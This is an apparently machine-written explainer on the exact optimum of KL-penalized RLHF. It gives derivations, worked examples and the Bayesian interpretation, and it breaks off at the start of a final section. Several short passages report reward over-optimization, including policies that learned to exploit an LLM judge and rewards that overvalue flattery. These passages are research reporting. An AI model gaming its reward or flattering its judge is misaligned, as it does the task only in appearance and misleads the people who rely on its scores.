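# The closed-form optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning as a fixed training target

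## What does training with a reward and a KL penalty involve?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial training on text so that its responses score higher on some measure of quality, called the reward. Most versions maximize the reward minus a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a fixed earlier version of itself. Unusually for deep learning, this problem has an exact solution that can be written in one line. The solution multiplies the earlier model's probability for each response by an exponential of that response's reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. It depends only on the earlier model, the reward and the weight of the penalty, so nothing that happens during training changes it. It is much less clear how well this solution describes the models that real training runs produce.

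A language model writes its response to a prompt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws the next token from those probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. For a given prompt, the model is therefore a probability distribution over complete responses, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats it this way. In reinforcement learning this distribution is called a policy, written π, and π(y) is the probability of response y. The notation can omit the prompt because training averages the same problem over many prompts.

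A reward r(y) is a number assigned to each response. For qualities like helpfulness, developers get it from a reward model, a second network that they train on human comparisons. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*) asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt, then fitted a network so that the difference between two responses' scores gives the log odds that a labeler prefers the first to the second. In mathematics or programming, an automatic checker can replace the reward model. The example in *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) extracts the final answer from a solution and returns 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise.

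### The training loop

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three stages. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, then trained the reward model on rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts without human labels. In the last stage, the current policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the network's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The updated policy then responds to the next batch. This training is on-policy, meaning that the policy generates its own training data.

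Training usually updates the weights with a form of policy gradient, which raises the probability of a sampled response in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a baseline, and lowers it when the reward is below the baseline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes in detail the two algorithms that dominate the literature.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, gets its baseline from an extra network that predicts the remaining reward at each token. PPO takes a few gradient steps on each batch. Once those steps have changed a token's probability by more than a set ratio in the direction that raises expected reward, a clipping rule removes that token's contribution to the gradient.

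DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) omits the extra network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It uses the same clipping as PPO.

### What reward alone would do

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The starting model, π₀, gives them probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. C has the highest reward, but the starting model writes it only 1% of the time.

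The average reward under π₀ is 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.11. The policy with the highest average reward always answers C and averages 2, because any probability on A or B lowers the average. This policy is the best regardless of the probabilities π₀ assigns.

Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they distinguish it from problems caused by poor exploration or a faulty reward. A learner that sampled every response equally often would still face the same optimum. And even if C really is the best response, one might not want a model that can produce nothing else. They cite translation, summarization and dialogue among the tasks where researchers have seen maximizing reward make text less fluent and less varied.

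### The penalty and the objective

The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from π₀. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, defined for two distributions p and q as

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The KL divergence of p from q is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric. If π₀ produces C with probability 0.01, the divergence of "always C" from π₀ is log(1/0.01), about 4.61 using natural logarithms. The divergence of π₀ from "always C" is infinite, because π₀ sometimes produces A and B and "always C" never does. RLHF puts the trained policy first and π₀ second, so the penalty can stay finite when the policy stops producing responses that are likely under π₀, but it is large when the policy favours responses that are very unlikely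 under π₀. The penalty is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under π₀.

Subtracting the penalty from the average reward gives the objective:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here E_π[r] is the average reward under π, and the penalty weight β is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of divergence. The reference model π₀ is often the supervised fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts, though Lambert notes that it can also be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. Below are the results for three policies in the example.

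| Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | KL from π₀ | J at β = 1 | J at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 (π₀ itself) | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 0, 0, 1 (always C) | 2.00 | 4.61 | −2.61 | 1.54 |

With β = 1, "always C" scores far below the other two policies, and the modest shift in the middle row scores higher than not moving at all. With β = 0.1, the penalty is small enough that "always C" scores highest. "Always C" and not moving score equally at β ≈ 0.41. None of these three is the exact optimum, which is π₀ reweighted by exp(r/β).

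There are too many possible responses to compute the sum in the KL divergence, so implementations estimate it from samples. For each token in a sampled response, they subtract the log-probability under π₀ from the log-probability under the current policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the reward model's score is given at the end of the response and the penalty is spread over its tokens. PPO implementations typically subtract the penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. Shah and colleagues show that these two placements can produce different gradients, so whether GRPO's updates converge to the optimum of J is a separate question from what that optimum is.

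### How the penalty entered language-model training

The objective is older than its use on language models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to work on optimal control by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to pretrained models that generated melodies and text encodings of molecules. For melodies, they trained a recurrent network on existing music, froze a copy, and then trained the network further, using rules of music theory as a reward and penalizing divergence from the frozen copy. Their formula divides the reward by a constant, which is equivalent to multiplying the divergence by β as J does.

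Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the objective to open-ended conversation. Their models learned off-policy from a fixed batch of recorded chats with people, with rewards based on cues such as the sentiment of the human's replies. The on-policy loop came the same year, when Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used PPO to fine-tune a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 with the penalty and a reward model trained on human choices.

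They gave several reasons for the penalty. It acts like an entropy bonus, which keeps the outputs varied. It also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. In their style tasks, it was part of the task definition, because labelers judged only the style of a continuation and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Ouyang and colleagues kept the penalty for InstructGPT to limit over-optimization, in which a policy finds responses that the reward model scores too highly. They also added a term that rewards the model for assigning high probability to its original pretraining text, to recover performance lost on standard benchmarks. By default, the name InstructGPT refers to models trained with this term, so J is only part of their training objective.

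In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert calls the KL penalty the most popular form of regularization and says that most RLHF implementations use it. But many recipes that train reasoning models on checkable problems drop it, including Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1. Lambert connects this with longer training runs, in which developers want the policy to explore freely, and with rewards that are harder to over-optimize than a learned preference score.

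The second of those reasons assumes that the penalty protects against a flawed reward, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes policies that learned to exploit the language model scoring them. Adding a penalty, at four weights from 0.001 to 0.1, barely changed the exploitation. The sweep covered one policy model and one judge, but it agrees with a 2023 result from Gao and colleagues. Shah and colleagues find that the penalty can serve a different purpose, stabilizing training when the samples come from an out-of-date copy of the policy.

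*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out that the reference model disappears from the objective when β = 0. The reference model still matters as the starting point for training, but the formula for the optimum doesn't capture that effect. Results derived from π₀·exp(r/β) apply directly only to runs that keep the penalty.

### The objective, its optimum and the trained network

Three things are easily confused in discussions of this kind of training. J is a function that assigns a number to any distribution over responses. The target distribution, π\*, is the distribution that maximizes J. The trained network, π_θ, with weights θ, is the result of a finite training run.

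The objective and the optimization can fail separately. If the reward model scores flattery too highly, J is a bad objective and π\* is a bad target, and a better optimizer won't fix that. Even with a good reward, π_θ may be far from π\* if the run stops early. Korbak and colleagues make much the same distinction between specifying the wrong target and failing to approximate the right one. On a task where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimum, their policies were still clearly short of it after two million samples, though longer training closed most of the gap.

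π\* has a property that π_θ may lack. Call a result path-independent if it does not depend on the order, route or random events of training. π\* is path-independent trivially, since π₀, r and β fix it before training begins. For π_θ there is an obvious reason for doubt, which is that the training data come from the learner. Someone who trains a network on a fixed dataset can shuffle the examples, and the dataset is still the same. In on-policy training, an early accident changes which examples come later.

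In the A, B, C example, suppose each update uses five sampled responses, the number per prompt that Shah and colleagues used in their main experiments. At the start, about 95% of such groups don't contain C (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951). One run draws C in its first group, raises C's probability, and so samples C more often afterwards. Another run draws four As and a B, and shifts probability from A to B. The two runs then train on different data, even though π₀, r and β are identical. The penalty pulls both towards the same π\*, so the difference might disappear with enough samples and steps, but it might also persist.

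Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different KL divergences from the reference model. For a fixed reward and a fixed β, π\* has exactly one divergence from π₀, so at most one of two such runs can have reached π\*. The runs might still have reached the same divergence with more training. To make their models comparable, the researchers let β vary in some experiments, raising it when the divergence exceeded a chosen value and lowering it when the divergence fell short. This is a sensible fix, but it makes β depend on the run, and π\* changes whenever β changes.

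The reward can change too. In their online experiments, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times during the run, using new human judgments of the current policy's outputs. With such retraining, the policy affects the reward that trains it, and the target is fixed only between retrainings.

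## Why does the optimum have the form π₀·exp(r/β)?

For a single prompt, the distribution that maximizes J is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta).$$

Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. The normalizing constant Z, which makes the probabilities sum to one, is also the average of exp(r/β) over responses drawn from π₀. It depends on the prompt but not on the policy being trained.

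### Rewriting the objective

The proof needs a few lines of algebra and one fact about the KL divergence. Written as a single sum, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

Taking the logarithm of the formula for π\* and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

Now substitute this into the sum. The π₀ terms cancel, and β·log Z comes out in front because it is the same for every response:

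$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't contain π at all. Maximizing J is therefore the same problem as minimizing the KL divergence from π\*. (The penalty in the original objective is a different divergence, the one from π₀.)

The fact about KL divergence, known as Gibbs' inequality, is that it is positive unless the two distributions are equal. This follows from log x ≤ x − 1, where equality holds only at x = 1. Applied to x = π\*/π, it gives

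$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)=\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\le\sum_y\pi(y)\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}-1\right]\le 0.$$

So J can't exceed β·log Z, and only π\* reaches that value. This proves, without calculus, that the optimum exists and is unique. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives a family of classical results the same way, using only the non-negativity of the KL divergence. The derivation that papers on language models often cite, from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), also ends with Gibbs' inequality.

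The identity also implies that any policy π, however it was trained, scores exactly β·KL(π‖π\*) below the maximum.

The only condition is that Z must be finite. A finite vocabulary and a limit on response length guarantee this because they allow only finitely many responses. Dymetman notes that without a length limit, an upper bound on the reward is enough. J averages over many prompts, but an unrestricted policy can be chosen separately for each one, so the result applies prompt by prompt. A network uses the same weights for all prompts, so changing its policy for one prompt may also change it for others.

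*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) mentions that one can also find π\* with Lagrange multipliers, by setting the derivative of J to zero subject to the probabilities summing to one. This method makes it easier to see where the exponential comes from. At the optimum, r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must have the same value for every response, because otherwise moving a little probability from a response with a lower value to one with a higher value would raise J. An extra unit of reward must therefore be balanced by an extra 1/β in the log ratio, and inverting the logarithm turns this into a factor of exp(1/β) in the probability ratio.

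### The three-response example

In the running example, π₀ gives A, B and C probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 0.5, exp(r/β) is 1 for A, 7.39 for B and 54.60 for C. Multiplying by π₀ gives weights of 0.900, 0.665 and 0.546. Dividing each weight by their sum, Z ≈ 2.111, gives the target, (0.43, 0.32, 0.26).

| β | π\* for A, B, C | Average reward | KL from π₀ | J = β·log Z |
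|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89, 0.10, 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.0006 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 0.74, 0.20, 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.198 |
| 0.5 | 0.43, 0.32, 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.374 |
| 0.25 | 0.03, 0.14, 0.84 | 1.81 | 3.67 | 0.893 |

We can check the last column against the original definition of J. At β = 0.5, the average reward is 0.832 and the divergence from π₀ is 0.917, so J = 0.832 − 0.5 × 0.917 ≈ 0.374. The formula gives the same value, since 0.5 × log 2.111 ≈ 0.374. The balancing condition also holds, because r − β·log(π\*/π₀) is about 0.374 for each of the three responses.

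The gap identity gives how far each earlier policy falls short of the optimum. The modest shift to (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) scored 0.186 at β = 1, which is 0.012 below the optimum. "Always C" falls short by about 0.00004 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.5 it falls short by 0.68, which is 0.5 × log(1/0.259), because π\* gives C a probability of 0.259.

A policy that gives C no probability, but splits its probability between A and B in the same ratio as π\*, has a divergence from π\* of log(1/0.741) ≈ 0.30. At β = 0.5 it therefore scores 0.224, which is 0.15 below the optimum but still about twice the 0.11 that π₀ scores. A run could improve J substantially and still miss a response that should make up a quarter of its output.

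For a real language model, one can estimate J from samples, but the size of the gap also depends on Z. Zhang (2026) points out in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* that Z is an average over every possible outcome, so computing it exactly would require the reward of each one.

### What changes the target and what doesn't

As β grows, exp(r/β) approaches 1 for every response and π\* returns to π₀. At β = 10 the example has barely moved.

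As β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates its probability on the responses with the highest reward. Responses that tie for the highest reward have the same exponential factor, so they keep the proportions they had under π₀, and the limit is π₀ conditioned on maximal reward. Suppose two correct answers both earn 1, everything else earns 0, and π₀ gives the correct answers probabilities 0.06 and 0.02. In the limit their probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, whereas maximizing reward alone, with β exactly zero, makes every division of probability between them optimal.

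The maximum of J, β·log Z, approaches the average reward under π₀ as β grows (0.11 in the example) and the highest reward available under π₀ as β shrinks (2 in the example). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, uses the same interpolation between mean and maximum to analyze flawed rewards. He also considers maximizing reward under a fixed limit on the KL divergence, with no penalty in the objective. The solution is again a tilt of π₀, with β set to the value that makes the KL divergence equal the limit. Setting a KL limit therefore selects a policy from the same family as setting a penalty weight.

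Adding a constant to every reward multiplies each weight and Z by the same factor, so π\* stays the same, even if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. One therefore can't fully recover a reward from its optimal policy, which determines the differences between rewards for the same prompt but not their absolute level (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*). *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) uses the fact that human comparisons depend only on the difference between two responses' rewards. The unknown β·log Z cancels in that difference, so DPO can write the difference in terms of π_θ and π₀ and fit the network to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

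The reward and β enter the formula only as the ratio r/β, so doubling the reward changes the target unless β doubles as well. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the reward.

A response with zero probability under π₀ also has zero probability under π\*, because multiplying zero by a finite factor gives zero. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) covers policies that give such a response positive probability. Their KL penalty is infinite, so with bounded rewards both sides of the gap identity equal −∞. Language models rarely assign exactly zero probability to anything, but the ratio π\*/π₀ still can't exceed exp(R/β), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is about 22,000, so a correct answer that π₀ produces once in a trillion tries would still be very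 rare under π\*.

### One token at a time

A language model has no direct way to draw whole responses from π\*, because it writes one token after another. The required next-token probabilities follow from the definition of conditional probability. Let s be the text so far and a a candidate for the next token. Summing the tilted weights of all the responses that begin with s and a, and dividing by the sum for all those that begin with s, gives

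$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\exp(r/\beta)\mid s,a]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\exp(r/\beta)\mid s]}.$$

The averages are over the ways π₀ might finish the response. Each token's probability rises or falls according to what could come after it.

Suppose B and C begin with the same word and A begins with a different one. Under π₀, the shared word has probability 0.10, and the response then continues to C with probability 0.10. At β = 0.5, the average of exp(r/β) after the shared word is 0.9 × 7.39 + 0.1 × 54.60 ≈ 12.11, compared with 2.11 at the start of the response. The shared word's probability under the optimum is therefore 0.10 × 12.11/2.11 ≈ 0.574. The probability of continuing from that word to C rises from 0.10 to 0.10 × 54.60/12.11 ≈ 0.451. Multiplying these two probabilities gives 0.259 for C, the same as before.

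Define the soft value of a prefix as V(s) = β·log E[exp(r/β) | s], which measures how promising the prefix is in units of reward. The next-token formula then becomes π₀(a|s)·exp((V(s,a) − V(s))/β), where V(s,a) is the soft value after adding the token. A reward that arrives only at the end therefore determines the right adjustment at every token. The formula also implies that β times a token's log ratio is the change in soft value that the token produces, which *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves for rewards over partial responses. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) gives the sum of the log ratios over a complete response as r/β − log Z.

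The KL penalties on individual tokens also add up over a response. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that they are equivalent to a penalty on the complete sequence, as long as later tokens aren't discounted. Applying the penalty token by token, as most implementations do, therefore doesn't change the optimum of J.

After the shared word, the soft value is 1.25, higher than the average reward of 1.1 under π₀, because exponentiating before averaging gives the rare good outcome more weight. Tilting each token by the average reward instead of the soft value would give the shared word a probability of 0.50 and C a probability of 0.226, below its correct 0.259. Zhang finds a similar discrepancy in general when each token is tilted by its advantage, which is how much it raises the expected reward under the sampling policy. This usually does not produce the response-level optimum, while tilting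 by the optimal soft values does.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) sets the reward to the model's own log-probability, log π₀(y). The target is then proportional to π₀ raised to the power 1 + 1/β, or π₀ squared at β = 1. Sampling at half the usual temperature does not generally give this squared distribution, because it squares and renormalizes each next-token distribution separately.

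The shortcut fails, for example, when the first token is *a* with probability 0.4 or *b* with probability 0.6, and *a* has only one possible ending while *b* has ten equally likely ones. Squaring the token probabilities gives 0.16 for *a* and 0.36 for *b*, so the shortcut starts with *a* about 31% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of complete responses gives 0.16 for the single response that starts with *a* and a total of 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 for the ten that start with *b*, so the true target starts with *a* about 82% of the time. Tomihari and Sato prove that the discrepancy depends on how spread out the possible endings are after each token, which a rule based only on next-token probabilities cannot take into account.

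The optimum can be computed exactly in small cases. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, assume that the next token depends only on a fixed window of recent tokens and that the reward is a sum of local terms. One can then work backwards from the end of the response, multiplying at each step by a matrix of transition probabilities and exponentiated rewards. The reference model uses the same rule at every position, but the optimal policy takes future rewards into account, so its rule changes with position, most noticeably near the end. The method is infeasible for a real model, since a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of three tokens already give about 10¹⁴ states.

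### How much reward a given divergence buys

The example has only three reward values. A learned reward model gives a continuous range of scores, and the simplest useful assumption is that the scores under π₀ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Tilting multiplies this density by exp(r/β), so the exponent becomes

$$-\frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{r}{\beta}.$$

Completing the square shows that tilting by exp(r/β) gives another Gaussian with the same standard deviation and a mean shifted from μ to μ + σ²/β.

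The cost follows from log Z, which for a Gaussian is μ/β + σ²/(2β²). Since π\* attains J = β·log Z, its divergence from π₀ is the average reward under π\* divided by β, minus log Z:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac{\mu+\sigma^2/\beta}{\beta}-\frac{\mu}{\beta}-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}.$$

Eliminating β leaves a relation between the two quantities that one can measure:

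$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\mu=\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

The gain in reward grows with the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. The penalty, β·KL, is σ²/(2β), half the gain. Bai and colleagues observed a square-root pattern of this kind in RLHF runs, and Korbak and colleagues later listed it among the regularities that their Bayesian account had yet to explain. The Gaussian calculation may explain the pattern for policies that are tilts of π₀, but it doesn't show that a policy partway through training is one.

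Mroueh proves a broader result, in which the same expression is an upper limit for any policy. He assumes that the reward under π₀ is sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The limit can be derived from the gap identity. No policy's J exceeds β·log Z, and the sub-Gaussian assumption keeps β·log Z at or below μ + σ²/(2β). Therefore

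$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mu\le\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

for every positive β. The right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2·KL), where it equals σ·√(2·KL). Mroueh concludes that under this assumption a better algorithm can't break the limit. Heavier reward tails under the reference model would raise it.

The A, B, C example shows why the assumption about tails matters. The standard deviation of reward under π₀ is 0.34, and at β = 0.5 the square-root formula predicts a gain of 0.47. The actual gain is 0.72. C has a probability of only 1% under π₀, but its reward is almost six standard deviations above the mean, much farther than a 1% event would be under a Gaussian. Bounded rewards are always sub-Gaussian, but here σ must be larger than the standard deviation. For rewards with a range of 2, σ = 1 is always large enough, and it gives an upper limit of 1.35 on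 the gain.

A similar calculation shows the effect of tilting by the wrong reward. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (Karczewski, Blohm et al., 2026) considers a true reward and an approximation that are jointly Gaussian under the reference model. With the penalty weight included, the KL divergence between the two tilted distributions is the variance of the difference between the rewards, divided by 2β². If the approximation is a constant, this reduces to the σ²/(2β²) above. If it explains 90% of the variance in the true reward, the divergence is a tenth of what it is for π₀. By the gap identity, the loss in J is the variance of the error divided by 2β, so the same error lowers J more when the penalty is weaker.

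Real errors may be much less evenly spread. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) bounds the loss by the same variance term times a coverage factor, which is large when the policies of interest favour responses that are rare in the sample used to measure the error. In one of the paper's examples, π₀ produces bad responses with total probability ε, and a faulty reward scores them γ higher than good ones. The tilted policy gives bad responses at least half of its probability once β falls to γ/log((1−ε)/ε). With γ = 1 and ε = 1%, this threshold is about 0.22. Making bad responses a hundred times rarer cuts the average squared error by the same factor, but lowers the threshold only to about 0.11.

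### The history of the formula

The mathematics is much older than language models. Dividing the gap identity by β and writing f for r/β turns its maximum into

$$\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\exp f]=\max_{\pi}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\right\}.$$

In statistical physics this is the Gibbs variational principle. Energy corresponds to negative reward and temperature to β. The maximizing distribution is the Boltzmann distribution, which minimizes free energy. In probability theory the equation is associated with Donsker and Varadhan, who used it to study the probabilities of rare events. Karczewski and colleagues credit the exponential tilt to Donsker and Varadhan's 1983 paper.

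Control theorists came to the formula through problems in which an agent takes many steps, as a language model does when it writes tokens. According to Dymetman, Kappen used path integrals in 2005, and Todorov independently introduced linearly solvable decision problems in 2007. These problems are called linearly solvable because exp(V/β) for one state, where V is the soft value, is a weighted average of exp(V/β) for the states that can follow it. The usual equation for values in control theory contains a maximum over actions, which makes it nonlinear and harder to solve. Balasundaram and Rameshwar's backward calculation relies on the same linearity.

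In his 2010 thesis, Ziebart derived the exponential form for a uniform reference distribution, where the KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus. Levine's 2018 tutorial presented such results as control as inference, which treats choosing good actions as inferring which actions are likely given a good outcome. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that the proof is mathematically the same as the one that justifies variational inference, a standard method for approximating a probability distribution that is too hard to compute.

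According to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tuned language models largely rediscovered the formula. Korbak and colleagues, however, used Levine's framework to argue that π\* is a Bayesian posterior with π₀ as its prior.

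## In what sense is this Bayesian updating?

Bayes' rule revises the probability of a hypothesis by multiplying its prior probability by the likelihood (the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true) and rescaling the results to sum to one. The formula for π\* has the same form. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as literal Bayesian updating, with π₀ as the prior, exp(r/β) as the likelihood, and π\* as the posterior, which training with the penalty approximates. The algebra is correct, but how much this interpretation explains depends on what one counts as the evidence and on whether the model's own sampling is the only source of chance.

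### The optimality variable

A reward is a score, and Bayes' rule needs a probability. Korbak and colleagues get from one to the other with a device from control as inference, as Levine (2018) presents it in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. The device is an invented yes/no event, the optimality variable O. O = 1 means that the response is optimal, and its probability is

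$$p(O=1\mid y)=\exp(r(y)/\beta).$$

A probability can't exceed one, so this definition requires rewards of zero or less. This restriction is mild because, if the reward has an upper limit, one can subtract that limit from every reward without changing π\*. Levine points out that one can also drop the event and treat exp(r/β) as just a weight, with the same results.

Bayes' rule now gives the probability of a response, given that it is optimal:

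$$p(y\mid O=1)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,p(O=1\mid y)}{p(O=1)}=\pi^*(y).$$

In the A, B, C example, the highest reward is 2, so the shifted rewards are −2, −1 and 0. At β = 0.5, the three responses' probabilities of counting as optimal are 0.018, 0.135 and 1. Multiplying these by π₀ and rescaling gives (0.43, 0.32, 0.26), the same target as before.

We can simulate the event by drawing responses from π₀ and keeping each one with probability p(O = 1 | y). The kept responses follow π\* exactly. In the example, we would keep about one draw in 26.

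The Bayesian reading is most natural when the reward is already a log-probability. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, r(y) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the likelihood is that probability, and π\* is literally a Bayesian posterior, the distribution of texts from π₀ given that they are inoffensive.

### Training as variational inference

The denominator p(O = 1) is Z for the shifted rewards, and computing it exactly is impractical. Variational inference avoids this calculation by searching a family of easy-to-handle distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Here the family is the set of distributions the network can represent.

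The search needs a quantity that one can estimate without knowing the denominator. Take any policy π, and multiply and divide by it inside the sum:

$$\log p(O=1)=\log\sum_y \pi(y)\,\frac{\pi_0(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{\pi(y)}\ \ge\ \sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi_0(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{\pi(y)}.$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound. The "evidence" is O = 1, and the bound sits below its log-probability whatever π is. Splitting the logarithm gives

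$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}{\beta}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}.$$

The objective of KL-penalized training is therefore an evidence lower bound multiplied by β. By the gap identity, the bound falls short of the log evidence by KL(π‖π\*). Korbak and colleagues see this as the justification for the penalty. In their view, the penalty follows from the derivation because any approximation to a posterior has to account for the prior, whereas the reinforcement learning view treats it as an extra term added because training went badly without it.

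### Choosing a target and approximating it

They claim that the Bayesian view helps in practice by separating modelling from inference. Modelling is deciding which distribution the model ought to have, and inference is producing samples from that distribution or something close to it.

Exponentiating a reward is only one way to define the target distribution. If a dialogue system must never curse, one can multiply π₀ by 0 for responses that contain a curse and by 1 for all others, then renormalize. The clean responses keep their relative probabilities, and there is no need to choose a reward scale or β.

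Training a network is the variational approach to inference, but one can also leave the weights unchanged and change how responses are sampled. The simplest method is to reject unacceptable responses and sample again. In principle, this makes it possible to examine samples from a target distribution before training a network to match it.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* uses sampling for agents whose weights can't be accessed because they are available only through a commercial interface. The method runs 15 copies of the agent on the same task. A separate network predicts how well each partial run will turn out, and at chosen steps the method replaces poor runs with copies of promising ones. With exact predictions and enough copies, the weighted runs would approximate π\*. On SciWorld, a text simulator of elementary science tasks, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.25 in single runs, 0.62 when the best of 15 independent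 runs counted, and 0.67 with the method. On a crafting game, GPT-5.1 scored lower with the method (0.79) than with the best of 15 independent runs (0.89). These results show that the Bayesian view can suggest useful algorithms, but the method's scores don't measure closeness to π\*, because each is the score of the best run in the pool, and a draw from π\* would not always be the best run.

Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. One can write J as an expected reward by including the penalty in the reward, which becomes r(y) + β·log(π₀(y)/π(y)). But this reward depends on the policy being trained, unlike the fixed rewards of textbook reinforcement learning, and the textbook framework doesn't explain why one would choose it.

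They also argue that the divergence accounts for the success of RLHF, based on two comparisons. Maximizing reward without a divergence makes models degenerate, while minimizing a divergence without reinforcement learning works well. Their example of the second is Generative Distributional Control, which minimizes KL(π\*‖π_θ). This objective averages over samples from π\*, so it is not an expected reward under the policy, whereas maximizing J minimizes the reverse divergence, KL(π_θ‖π\*).

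The second comparison does show that reward maximization isn't necessary. The first looks weaker than it did in 2022, since developers of reasoning models now often omit the KL penalty. J equals an expected reward and also equals a negative divergence (up to a constant), so no result about its optimum can favour one description over the other. The choice has to depend on which description leads people to better targets and algorithms.

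### Evidence that nobody observed

In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, the evidence is something that happened, such as a positive test. Here, the developer stipulates O = 1 without anyone observing it, and also decides how strongly it should count.

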